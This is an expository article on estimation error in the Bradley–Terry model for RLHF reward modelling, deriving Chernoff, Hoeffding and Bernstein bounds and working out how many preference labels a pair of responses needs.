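# Estimation error in the Bradley–Terry model: Chernoff-type bounds for learning from pairwise preferences

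## The Bradley–Terry model of pairwise preferences

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of comparisons between pairs of items. It gives each item a numerical score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Statisticians have used the model to rank chess players, sports teams, wines and academic journals. In artificial intelligence, it is the usual starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model to produce more of the answers people prefer. In RLHF, the items are responses to a prompt. Annotators compare two responses at a time, developers fit a second model (the reward model) whose scores match the annotators' choices, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

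Annotators make a finite number of comparisons, and the outcome of each is partly random, so the fitted scores differ from the true scores. Existing theory bounds the likely size of this error, and the bounds depend on the exact form of the model.

### One prompt, two responses

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. Under the model, the probability that a judge prefers A is

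$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any real number to a probability. The score gap is $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, and A's win probability is $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the gap, and $\sigma(-\Delta) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, so the two win probabilities add up to one.

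| Score gap Δ | Win probability of A | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |

The odds, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\Delta}$, so each extra unit of gap multiplies them by about 2.7. As the gap grows from 0, the win probability rises more and more slowly, gaining 23 percentage points between gaps of 0 and 1 but only 7 between gaps of 2 and 3. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve, scaled so that a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

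Odds also multiply along a chain. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the model gives A an 88% chance against C even if nobody has compared the two. This reduces the number of comparisons the model needs, but it is also a strong assumption about how people judge. The model also assumes that the two responses do not interact. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for images, stating that the preference depends on the quality of each image separately, so a reward model can score an image on its own.

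### Origins

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two stimuli perceives each with some normally distributed random error and picks the one that seems stronger. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 as a way of rating chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the model is named after them. R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, which is why many papers call it the "Bradley–Terry–Luce" model.

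Paul Christiano and colleagues brought the model into deep reinforcement learning with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicted over the clip. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which caps the win probability at 95% however large the gap in scores.

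### Two derivations

Any S-shaped curve would turn gaps into probabilities, but two arguments lead to the logistic curve in particular. The survey by Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, presents both in full, along with several others.

**Random utility.** Follow Thurstone and suppose that the judge perceives $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, where the two ε are independent random errors, and prefers whichever is larger. Replace Thurstone's normal errors with Gumbel errors, a skewed distribution for which the chance of a value at or below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The judge prefers A when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + \Delta$. If $\varepsilon_A$ happens to equal $x$, the chance of this is $\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all values of $x$, with the Gumbel density $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$ as the weight, gives

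$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\!\left(-e^{-x}(1+e^{-\Delta})\right)dx = \int_0^\infty e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The middle step substitutes $s = e^{-x}$. The result is σ(Δ), so the difference of two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution.

Thompson and Singh gave a reason for assuming Gumbel errors in 1967, which Hamilton and colleagues retell. Suppose a sensation results from many small independent stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution approaches the normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, its distribution approaches the Gumbel for many common stimulus distributions, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. People comparing two chatbot answers can't tell which of these processes produced their preference, but the choice of model matters less than it may seem because the two usually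 give very similar fits in practice.

**Luce's choice axiom.** This route involves no hidden errors and starts from choices among several options. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability that a person picks item $i$ from a full set $T$, and $p_S(i)$ the probability that the person picks it from a smaller set $S$. The axiom requires

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

In words, narrowing the menu rescales the remaining probabilities but leaves their ratios alone. Now let $S$ contain only A and B, and define each score as $r_i = \ln p_T(i)$. Then

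$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_T(A)}{p_T(A)+p_T(B)} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Luce expected the axiom to hold for simple decisions but doubted it for complex ones, where people first sort the options into categories and the sorting affects the final pick. Choices among language-model responses raise the same doubt. Suppose we add a close paraphrase of A to a menu containing A and B. The paraphrase would presumably take most of its votes from A, but the axiom requires A and B to lose the same fraction of their votes.

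Both derivations show that the formula follows from plausible assumptions, but neither is evidence that annotators behave according to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

### Why labels reveal only score gaps

Adding the same constant $c$ to both scores does not change the win probabilities, because $(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish the scores 2 and 1 from the scores 102 and 101. In statistical terms, only the differences between scores are identifiable.

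Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. If a reward model gives 4 to a poem and 1 to a proof written for another prompt, the comparisons alone don't justify ranking the poem above the proof. The unit of the scale is also a convention. If the annotators' errors and the gaps between scores all doubled, the annotators' choices would look the same. Theorists remove this ambiguity by fixing the size of the errors at one.

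Adding the same constant to every score leaves the model's win probabilities unchanged, so the true scores are well defined only once that constant is fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the reward model's parameters to sum to zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits scores to the runs of software-engineering agents, re-centres them after every fitting step for the same reason. Because the constant is arbitrary, a reward model's raw score has no absolute meaning. The useful tests are whether the model predicts comparisons held back from training, whether its win probabilities match observed frequencies, and how a system trained on it behaves.

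### The likelihood and the reward-model loss

A label is one recorded judgement that one response of a pair is better. Suppose annotators supply $n$ of them. For label $i$, write $\Delta_i$ for the score gap between the two responses, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. If the labels are independent of each other, the probability of the whole dataset is a product:

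$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\Delta_i)^{y_i}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\bigr)^{1-y_i}.$$

With the labels held fixed and the scores allowed to vary, this expression is the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes it as large as possible. A product of thousands of numbers below one is awkward to compute, so practitioners take its logarithm, reverse the sign and minimise. Let $r_i^+$ be the score of the response the annotator chose and $r_i^-$ the score of the other one. The quantity to minimise is then

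$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1+e^{-(r_i^+ - r_i^-)}\right).$$

This is the logistic loss. Some papers write each term as $-\log \sigma(r_i^+ - r_i^-)$, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that the two forms are identical. A label adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. During fitting, each label raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's by one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, so less expected labels move the scores more.

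If $k$ out of $m$ labels for a single pair favour A, the best-fitting win probability is $k/m$ and the estimated gap is $\ln\bigl(k/(m-k)\bigr)$. Seven votes out of ten give a gap of 0.85. More generally, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that minimising the logistic loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed labels and the predicted win probabilities. This divergence measures the mismatch between two probability distributions.

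A reward model replaces the list of separate scores with a function $r_\theta(x, y)$, with adjustable parameters θ, that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The function is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs one number. Developers choose θ to minimise the same sum, and the function can then score responses that no annotator saw. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the same likelihood without a reward model. It trains the policy, which is the language model's own probability distribution over responses. According to the slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, DPO uses as the score a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's.

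The pairwise loss remains standard practice. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models and other AI systems uses Bradley–Terry models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the loss the default objective for reward modelling from pairwise preferences, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) treats it as part of the standard recipe. The labels can come from language models as well as people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies the loss to preference data from mixed sources, often judged by language models.

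The model is also used well beyond text. Developers of text-to-image and video generators train reward models with it. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the plain loss often produces sizeable reward gaps between two videos that annotators had judged equal, so it extends the model with a separate probability for a tie. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), on reinforcement learning from preferences, fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each user. For software-engineering agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares an agent's runs in pairs and turns the results into scores. With eight runs, it compares 20 of the 28 possible pairs.

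### Estimators, estimation error and the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ"

An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into a guess about an unknown quantity, and the guess is called an estimate. The formula $\ln\bigl(k/(m-k)\bigr)$ is an estimator of the score gap. The estimate is partly random because the labels are, and ten new annotators would probably produce a different count.

The estimated gap can vary widely between datasets. Suppose the true gap is 1, so that each annotator prefers A with probability 0.73, and ten annotators each give one label. The most likely counts are seven and eight votes for A, which give estimates of 0.85 and 1.39. But about one such dataset in ten contains five or fewer votes for A, and then the estimated gap is zero or has the wrong sign. In about 4% of datasets, all ten annotators choose A and the estimated gap is infinite.

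This scatter would disappear with unlimited labels. The ideal objective is the expected loss, an average over every comparison that annotators might make. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains, practitioners cannot compute this average, so they minimise the average loss over a finite dataset. Estimation error is the distance between the scores estimated from the finite dataset and those that infinitely many labels would give.

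No one can promise that this distance is small, because an unlucky run of labels is always possible. Theorists therefore prove statements that hold except with some small failure probability, δ. Zhu and colleagues give a typical one for a reward model that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

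The left-hand side is the distance between the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^\star$. The subscript Σ means that errors count most heavily in the directions that the comparisons tested. On the right-hand side, $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the right-hand side. Greater certainty requires only a slightly larger bound. With 100 features, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the bound by only about 2%.

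The probability in such a statement describes the procedure for collecting labels. If δ were 0.05 and many teams each gathered $n$ fresh labels in the same way, the inequality would hold for at least 95% of them in the long run. A team cannot tell from its own dataset whether the inequality holds for it. The bound also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and δ does not include the risk that these assumptions are false.

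### Three sources of error

A fitted reward model can be wrong for three reasons, and more labels fix only one of them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) separate the three in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by imagining a learner who knows the exact share of the population that prefers each response in every pair and can give each response any score. Real training has only a sample of preferences and a reward model that can't assign scores freely, but even the ideal learner can fail.

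*Too few labels.* Real datasets contain a sparse sample of comparisons, often with a single label per pair, so the observed choices differ by chance from the population's true win probabilities. This is estimation error in the strict sense, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Concentration bounds measure it by limiting how far an average of random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value.

If a reward model's class of functions is too small, it can make errors that more labels won't fix. For example, a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of length and politeness gives equal scores to two answers of equal length and politeness, even if only one is correct. A richer class of functions removes this error, but it usually has more parameters to estimate and so needs more labels to reach the same precision.

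Some preferences cannot be reproduced by any set of scores. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each annotator is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Scores that matched these preferences would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The model is then misspecified. Halpern and colleagues call it correctly specified when some assignment of scores matches the true win probabilities. Under misspecification, more labels still bring the fitted scores closer to a fixed target, but that target does not reproduce what people prefer.

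## How many labels one pair of responses needs

The simplest case is one prompt with two responses, A and B, and $m$ annotators who each give one label. Let $X_i$ equal 1 if label $i$ favours A and 0 otherwise. A's share of the votes is $\hat p = (X_1 + \dots + X_m)/m$, and its expected value is the win probability $p$. A developer may use the labels to learn which response is better or how large the score gap is. The accuracy of either answer depends on how close $\hat p$ is to $p$, and a Chernoff bound limits the probability that they differ by much.

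### Deriving the Chernoff bound

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches a positive level $c$ is at most its average divided by $c$. For example, at most a tenth of the people in a country can earn at least ten times the average income, because otherwise their earnings alone would exceed the country's total.

Markov's inequality is weak when applied directly to a count of votes. Chernoff's method applies it to an exponential of the count instead. Pick any number $\lambda > 0$. The exponential function is increasing, so $\hat p \ge p + \varepsilon$ happens exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum X_i} \ge e^{\lambda m(p+\varepsilon)}$. Markov's inequality then gives

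$$P(\hat p \ge p+\varepsilon) \le \frac{E\left[e^{\lambda \sum X_i}\right]}{e^{\lambda m(p+\varepsilon)}}.$$

If the labels are independent, the average of the product $e^{\lambda X_1} \cdots e^{\lambda X_m}$ equals the product of the averages. Each $X_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so each factor averages $1 - p + pe^{\lambda}$, and

$$P(\hat p \ge p+\varepsilon) \le \left(\frac{1-p+pe^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda(p+\varepsilon)}}\right)^m.$$

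This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$e^{\lambda} = \frac{(1-p)(p+\varepsilon)}{p(1-p-\varepsilon)},$$

and substituting this back gives the Chernoff bound:

$$P(\hat p \ge p+\varepsilon) \le e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(p+\varepsilon\,\|\,p)}.$$

Swapping A and B in the same argument shows that the chance of falling short by ε is at most $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(p-\varepsilon\|p)}$. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, calls this the usual textbook proof. Herman Chernoff published his paper in 1952, but *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces the exponential step to Sergei Bernstein's work of 1924.

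The exponent contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two win probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(a\|b)$ is zero when $a = b$ and grows as they move apart. Another proof that Mulzer presents shows why it appears in the bound. Any sequence of $m$ labels in which A's share is at least $p+\varepsilon$ is at least $e^{m\,\mathrm{KL}(p+\varepsilon\|p)}$ times as probable under a win probability of $p+\varepsilon$ as under $p$. All these sequences together have a probability of at most 1 under $p+\varepsilon$, so their total probability under $p$ is at most $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(p+\varepsilon\|p)}$. The divergence is the average evidence, in nats (natural-log units), that each label supplies against $p$ when the true win probability is $p+\varepsilon$.

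The proof requires the labels to be independent. If a language model labels the pair 100 times with its randomness switched off, it returns the same verdict every time, so $\hat p$ is 0 or 1 and more labels never bring it closer to $p$. If annotators come from a finite pool and each votes only once, their votes are slightly dependent, but Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that his bound (derived below) still holds. The bound also holds when annotators have different win probabilities, in which case $\hat p$ concentrates around their average.

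### Hoeffding's bound and Bernstein's bound

The Chernoff bound has an awkward exponent, and Pinsker's inequality replaces it with a simpler one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) \ge 2(a-b)^2.$$

To see why this holds, fix $b$ and let $a$ vary. The divergence starts at zero with zero slope when $a = b$, and its second derivative is $1/(a(1-a))$, which is never less than 4. It therefore lies on or above the parabola $2(a-b)^2$. Putting this into the Chernoff bound gives Hoeffding's bound:

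$$P(\hat p \ge p+\varepsilon) \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Hoeffding's bound does not contain $p$, which makes it easy to use when planning a labelling budget. To keep $\hat p$ within ε of $p$ with failure probability at most δ, $m = \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ labels are enough. The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for both overestimates and underestimates. With δ = 0.05, 185 labels are enough for a margin of 10 percentage points, and 738 are enough for a margin of 5 points.

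The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates Markov's inequality with the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. This is also the chance that eight or more of ten annotators prefer A when the two responses are equally good. The table extends the example to 100 annotators and to the other bounds, including Chebyshev's inequality, which applies Markov's inequality to the squared distance from the average.

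| Method | 8 or more votes out of 10 | 80 or more votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Chebyshev | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Hoeffding | 0.17 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chernoff | 0.15 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exact probability | 0.055 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Markov's inequality does not improve with more votes, and Chebyshev's improves in proportion to $1/m$. The two exponential bounds shrink far faster.

Hoeffding's bound is loose for lopsided pairs because it treats every pair as if $p$ were 0.5, where votes vary most. Bernstein's bound uses the actual variance of a label, $p(1-p)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

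$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3m}.$$

With 100 labels and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's margin is 0.063 when $p = 0.95$, about half of Hoeffding's 0.122. When $p = 0.5$, the variance term in Bernstein's bound equals Hoeffding's margin, and the extra term raises the total to 0.132. For values of $p$ in between, which bound is tighter depends on the number of labels. Bernstein's is tighter from 38 labels onwards at $p = 0.75$, but only from about 1,600 at $p = 0.6$.

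The variance depends on $p$, which is unknown in advance. Maurer and Pontil's empirical version of the bound uses the variance of the observed labels instead. This widens the margin enough to matter for a single pair, although the textbook describes the increase as relatively small. If 95 of 100 labels favour A, the empirical margin is 0.146, which is wider than Hoeffding's. If 950 of 1,000 do, it is 0.027, compared with 0.039 for Hoeffding's.

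When labels can only favour A or B, it is better to use the Chernoff bound directly and find the range of $p$ for which $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \le \ln(1/\delta)/m$. The endpoints have no closed formula, but a computer finds them quickly by bisection. The result is never looser than Hoeffding's bound and is close to the tightest possible. Bernstein's bound is more useful when annotators may declare a tie and the developer records it as half a vote. If nearly everyone declares a tie, the labels barely vary, but the Chernoff bound is still as loose as it would be for fair coin tosses.

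### Putting two responses in the right order

Suppose A is the better response, so that Δ > 0 and $p > 0.5$. A majority vote picks the wrong response only if $\hat p$ falls to 0.5 or below. The Chernoff bound for shortfalls limits this chance to $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(0.5\|p)}$, and the exponent simplifies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,p) = -\tfrac12\ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr) = \ln\cosh(\Delta/2).$$

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which $p(1-p) = 1/(4\cosh^2(\Delta/2))$. The function cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, $\cosh x = (e^x + e^{-x})/2$. The chance that the worse response wins the vote is therefore at most $e^{-m\ln\cosh(\Delta/2)}$. It is enough to collect $m = \ln(1/\delta)/\ln\cosh(\Delta/2)$ labels, rounded up. Hoeffding's bound gives $m = \ln(1/\delta)/(2(p-0.5)^2)$. For δ = 0.05:

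| Win probability p | Score gap Δ | Labels by Hoeffding | Labels by Chernoff | Exact requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 150 | 147 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 24 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

For close pairs, the Chernoff and Hoeffding exponents are both approximately $\Delta^2/8$, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The two bounds differ for lopsided pairs. Hoeffding's exponent cannot exceed 0.5, so at δ = 0.05 the bound requires at least 6 labels, even if annotators almost always agree.

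The last column comes from adding up binomial probabilities. For $p = 0.6$ the exact requirement is about 65 labels. A vote picks the worse response 5.1% of the time with 65 labels and 4.8% of the time with 67. Both counts are less than half of the 147 labels that the Chernoff bound gives, because the bound keeps the exponential part of the error and drops a smaller factor. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* derives upper and lower limits on the probability of any particular vote count, and shows that the probability of an evenly split vote is roughly $0.8/\sqrt m$ times the Chernoff bound. With 65 labels that factor is about 0.1. Adding the probabilities of votes lost by wider margins brings the true error to about a fifth of the bound, or 0.051 against 0.265. At $p = 0.6$ the bound needs about 80 extra labels to fall by a factor of five, which accounts for the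 gap between 67 and 147.

This gap matters less when the failure probability is small. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the Chernoff bound gives 677 labels for the same pair, and the exact binomial calculation gives about 555. The binomial calculation is the better choice for a team labelling one pair. The Chernoff formula is more useful for proofs and for seeing how the requirement changes with Δ.

### Why no fixed-size vote has a better exponent

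Suppose a judge knows that one response leads by Δ and considers each response equally likely to be the leader. Each label then favors the first response with probability $p$ if it leads and $1-p$ if it trails. Given $m$ labels, the majority vote picks the leader that makes the observed labels more probable, so no other rule using the same labels has a lower average error.

Chernoff introduced a measure of how quickly this error can shrink. Nielsen (2022), in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, defines the Chernoff information between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

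$$C(P,Q) = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[-\ln \sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\right].$$

For our two possibilities the sum is $p^{\alpha}(1-p)^{1-\alpha} + (1-p)^{\alpha}p^{1-\alpha}$. Exchanging α and $1-\alpha$ leaves it unchanged, and it is convex in α, so its smallest value is at α = ½. That value is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the Chernoff information is

$$C = -\ln\bigl(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr) = \ln\cosh(\Delta/2),$$

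the exponent of the majority vote. Chernoff's theorem, as *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) states it, says that this is the best achievable exponent for the average error as the number of labels grows. The theorem also describes the exponent as the divergence from an intermediate distribution that is equally far from both possibilities. Here the intermediate distribution is a fair coin, since $\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,1-p)$. An evenly split vote is the least surprising way for the majority to fail.

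Some concentration bounds don't recover this exponent. *On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011) compares the exact exponent with one obtained from Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound to certain dependent sequences. When the two distributions are nearly identical, the exponent from Azuma's inequality can scale quite differently from the exact one. Hoeffding's bound avoids this problem for a single pair of responses, because its exponent approaches the exact one as the gap between the responses shrinks.

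### A lower limit on the number of labels

Chernoff's theorem describes very large $m$. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit that holds for every $m$. In the form that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses, any rule for deciding whether data came from $P$ or $Q$, when both are equally likely beforehand, has an average error of at least $\tfrac14 e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$. Here $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over the whole set of labels, so the divergence is $m$ times the divergence for one label:

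$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,1-p) = (2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta\tanh(\Delta/2).$$

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and $\tanh(\Delta/2)$ equals $2p-1$ under the Bradley–Terry model. Any rule for ordering the two responses therefore errs with an average probability of at least $\tfrac14 e^{-m\Delta\tanh(\Delta/2)}$. To bring the error down to δ it needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/(4\delta))}{\Delta\tanh(\Delta/2)}$$

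labels. For $p = 0.6$ and δ = 0.05 this comes to 20 labels, against the 67 that the best rule actually needs. The lower limit is loose mainly because its exponent is about four times too large for close pairs, at $\Delta^2/2$ instead of $\Delta^2/8$. It measures the divergence all the way from $p$ to $1-p$, whereas the true exponent measures it only to the midpoint. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples it. Both exponents scale with Δ², so the lower limit does confirm that close pairs need a number of labels proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, whatever the method.

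*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a version of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality with a constant of about 0.35 instead of ¼, which raises the minimum from 20 labels to 24. Pinsker's inequality also gives a lower limit, but only at modest confidence, because it becomes vacuous once the divergence reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. At $p = 0.6$ this happens at 25 labels, so Pinsker's inequality can never show that more than 25 are necessary, however small δ is. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows that at least 154 are necessary. *On f-Divergences* (2018) uses another form of Bretagnolle and Huber's result, which becomes tighter than Pinsker's inequality at a divergence of about 1.59 nats.

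The argument also holds when a team chooses each comparison after seeing earlier answers, because the total divergence is still the sum of each label's expected contribution. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* includes this chain rule.

### From the win probability to the score gap

A developer who wants the size of the gap can convert an interval for $p$ into one for Δ. Under the model, $\Delta = \ln(p/(1-p))$, which increases with $p$, so converting the two endpoints is enough. If 70 of 100 labels favour A, the estimated gap is 0.85. At δ = 0.05, divided equally between the two ends, the Chernoff interval for $p$ runs from 0.568 to 0.813, and the interval for Δ runs from 0.27 to 1.47. Hoeffding's bound gives a slightly wider interval for Δ, from 0.26 to 1.63.

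Now suppose that 95 of 100 labels favour A. The Chernoff interval for $p$ is narrower, from 0.869 to 0.989, but the interval for Δ is more than twice as wide, from 1.89 to 4.48, because the logistic curve is flat near $p = 1$. Hoeffding's upper limit for $p$ exceeds 1, so it gives no upper limit on Δ.

A standard approximation expresses this as a variance. The variance of $\hat p$ is $p(1-p)/m$. A small change in $p$ changes Δ by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much, and variances scale with the square of that factor, so

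$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{(p(1-p))^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{m} = \frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}.$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the information per label, meaning the Fisher information about the gap from one label. It is also the slope of σ at Δ. It equals 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.0475 when $p = 0.95$, and for large gaps it falls roughly as $e^{-\Delta}$. The standard error of the estimated gap, which measures its typical error, is the square root of the variance. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.2 for two equally good responses and 0.46 when $p = 0.95$.

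### When every label agrees

The variance formula assumes that at least one annotator chose each response. If all $m$ annotators choose A, the estimated gap is infinite. With $p = 0.95$ and ten labels, the chance of this is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. It takes 59 labels to bring the chance below 5%.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*, discuss the problem for any number of items and cite a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957. The estimates are finite unless the items can be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. With two items, the estimates are finite unless the labels are unanimous. Statisticians call the same situation separation in logistic regression. Butler and Whelan also warn that fitting algorithms converge slowly or not at all when an estimate is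 infinite. If every label favours A, gradient-based training widens the gap between the two scores for as long as it continues, because the gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

If a pair has only one label, that label is trivially unanimous, so a reward model that could score every response separately would put an infinite gap between the two responses' scores.

Unanimous labels give a lower limit on the gap but no upper limit. The Chernoff bound is exact in this case, since the chance that ten out of ten labels favour A is $p^{10}$. If $p$ were below 0.74, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Ten unanimous labels therefore imply, at the 95% level, that the gap is at least 1.05.

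The usual repair is to add a penalty for large gaps. For ten unanimous labels, the fitted gap then minimises

$$10\ln(1+e^{-\Delta}) + \frac{c}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where the constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is where the pull of the labels, $10(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, equals the pull of the penalty, $c\Delta$. With $c = 1$ the gap is 1.63, and with $c = 0.1$ it is 3.36. The true gap at $p = 0.95$ is 2.94. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/c$.

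Another repair is to add imaginary votes. Adding half a vote to each response turns a result of ten out of ten into 10.5 against 0.5, which gives an estimated gap of 3.04. Adding a full vote to each gives 2.40 and is equivalent to assuming a logistic prior on the gap. Both repairs pull the estimate towards zero. This effect shrinks as labels accumulate, but with few labels the result depends heavily on the developer's choice of constant. For a unanimous pair, the prior alone determines the upper end of any finite interval.

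### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

A label gives the most information about the gap when the two responses are nearly equal, but such pairs also take the most labels to rank correctly. The third column of the table gives the approximate number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.2 in the gap, and the last column gives the Chernoff requirement for a correct majority vote at δ = 0.05.

| Win probability p | Information per label | Labels to measure the gap | Labels to order the pair |
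|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.250 | 100 | 3,742 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 104 | 147 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 133 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 278 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2,525 | 2 |

The two columns move in opposite directions because measuring the gap and ordering the pair require different precision. Measuring the gap to within 0.2 allows the same error for every pair, and each label reduces the error more when the pair is close. Ordering the pair requires an error smaller than the gap. At $p = 0.52$ the gap is 0.08, so an error of 0.2 could reverse the order. At $p = 0.99$ the gap is 4.6, so even a crude estimate has the right sign.

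A mistake matters less on a close pair, because a developer who picks the majority winner when it is the worse response loses only Δ units of score. Multiplying Δ by the Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on the expected loss. For large $m$ this limit is highest when Δ is about $2/\sqrt m$, where it is about $1.2/\sqrt m$. With 100 labels the expected loss is therefore at most about 0.12 for any Δ. A developer who only needs a good response can use far fewer than 3,742 labels on the closest pairs. Stopping as soon as one response has a clear lead also saves labels on the easy pairs, but the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds above assume that $m$ is fixed in advance, so they would need a correction.

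## Ranking many items from partial comparisons

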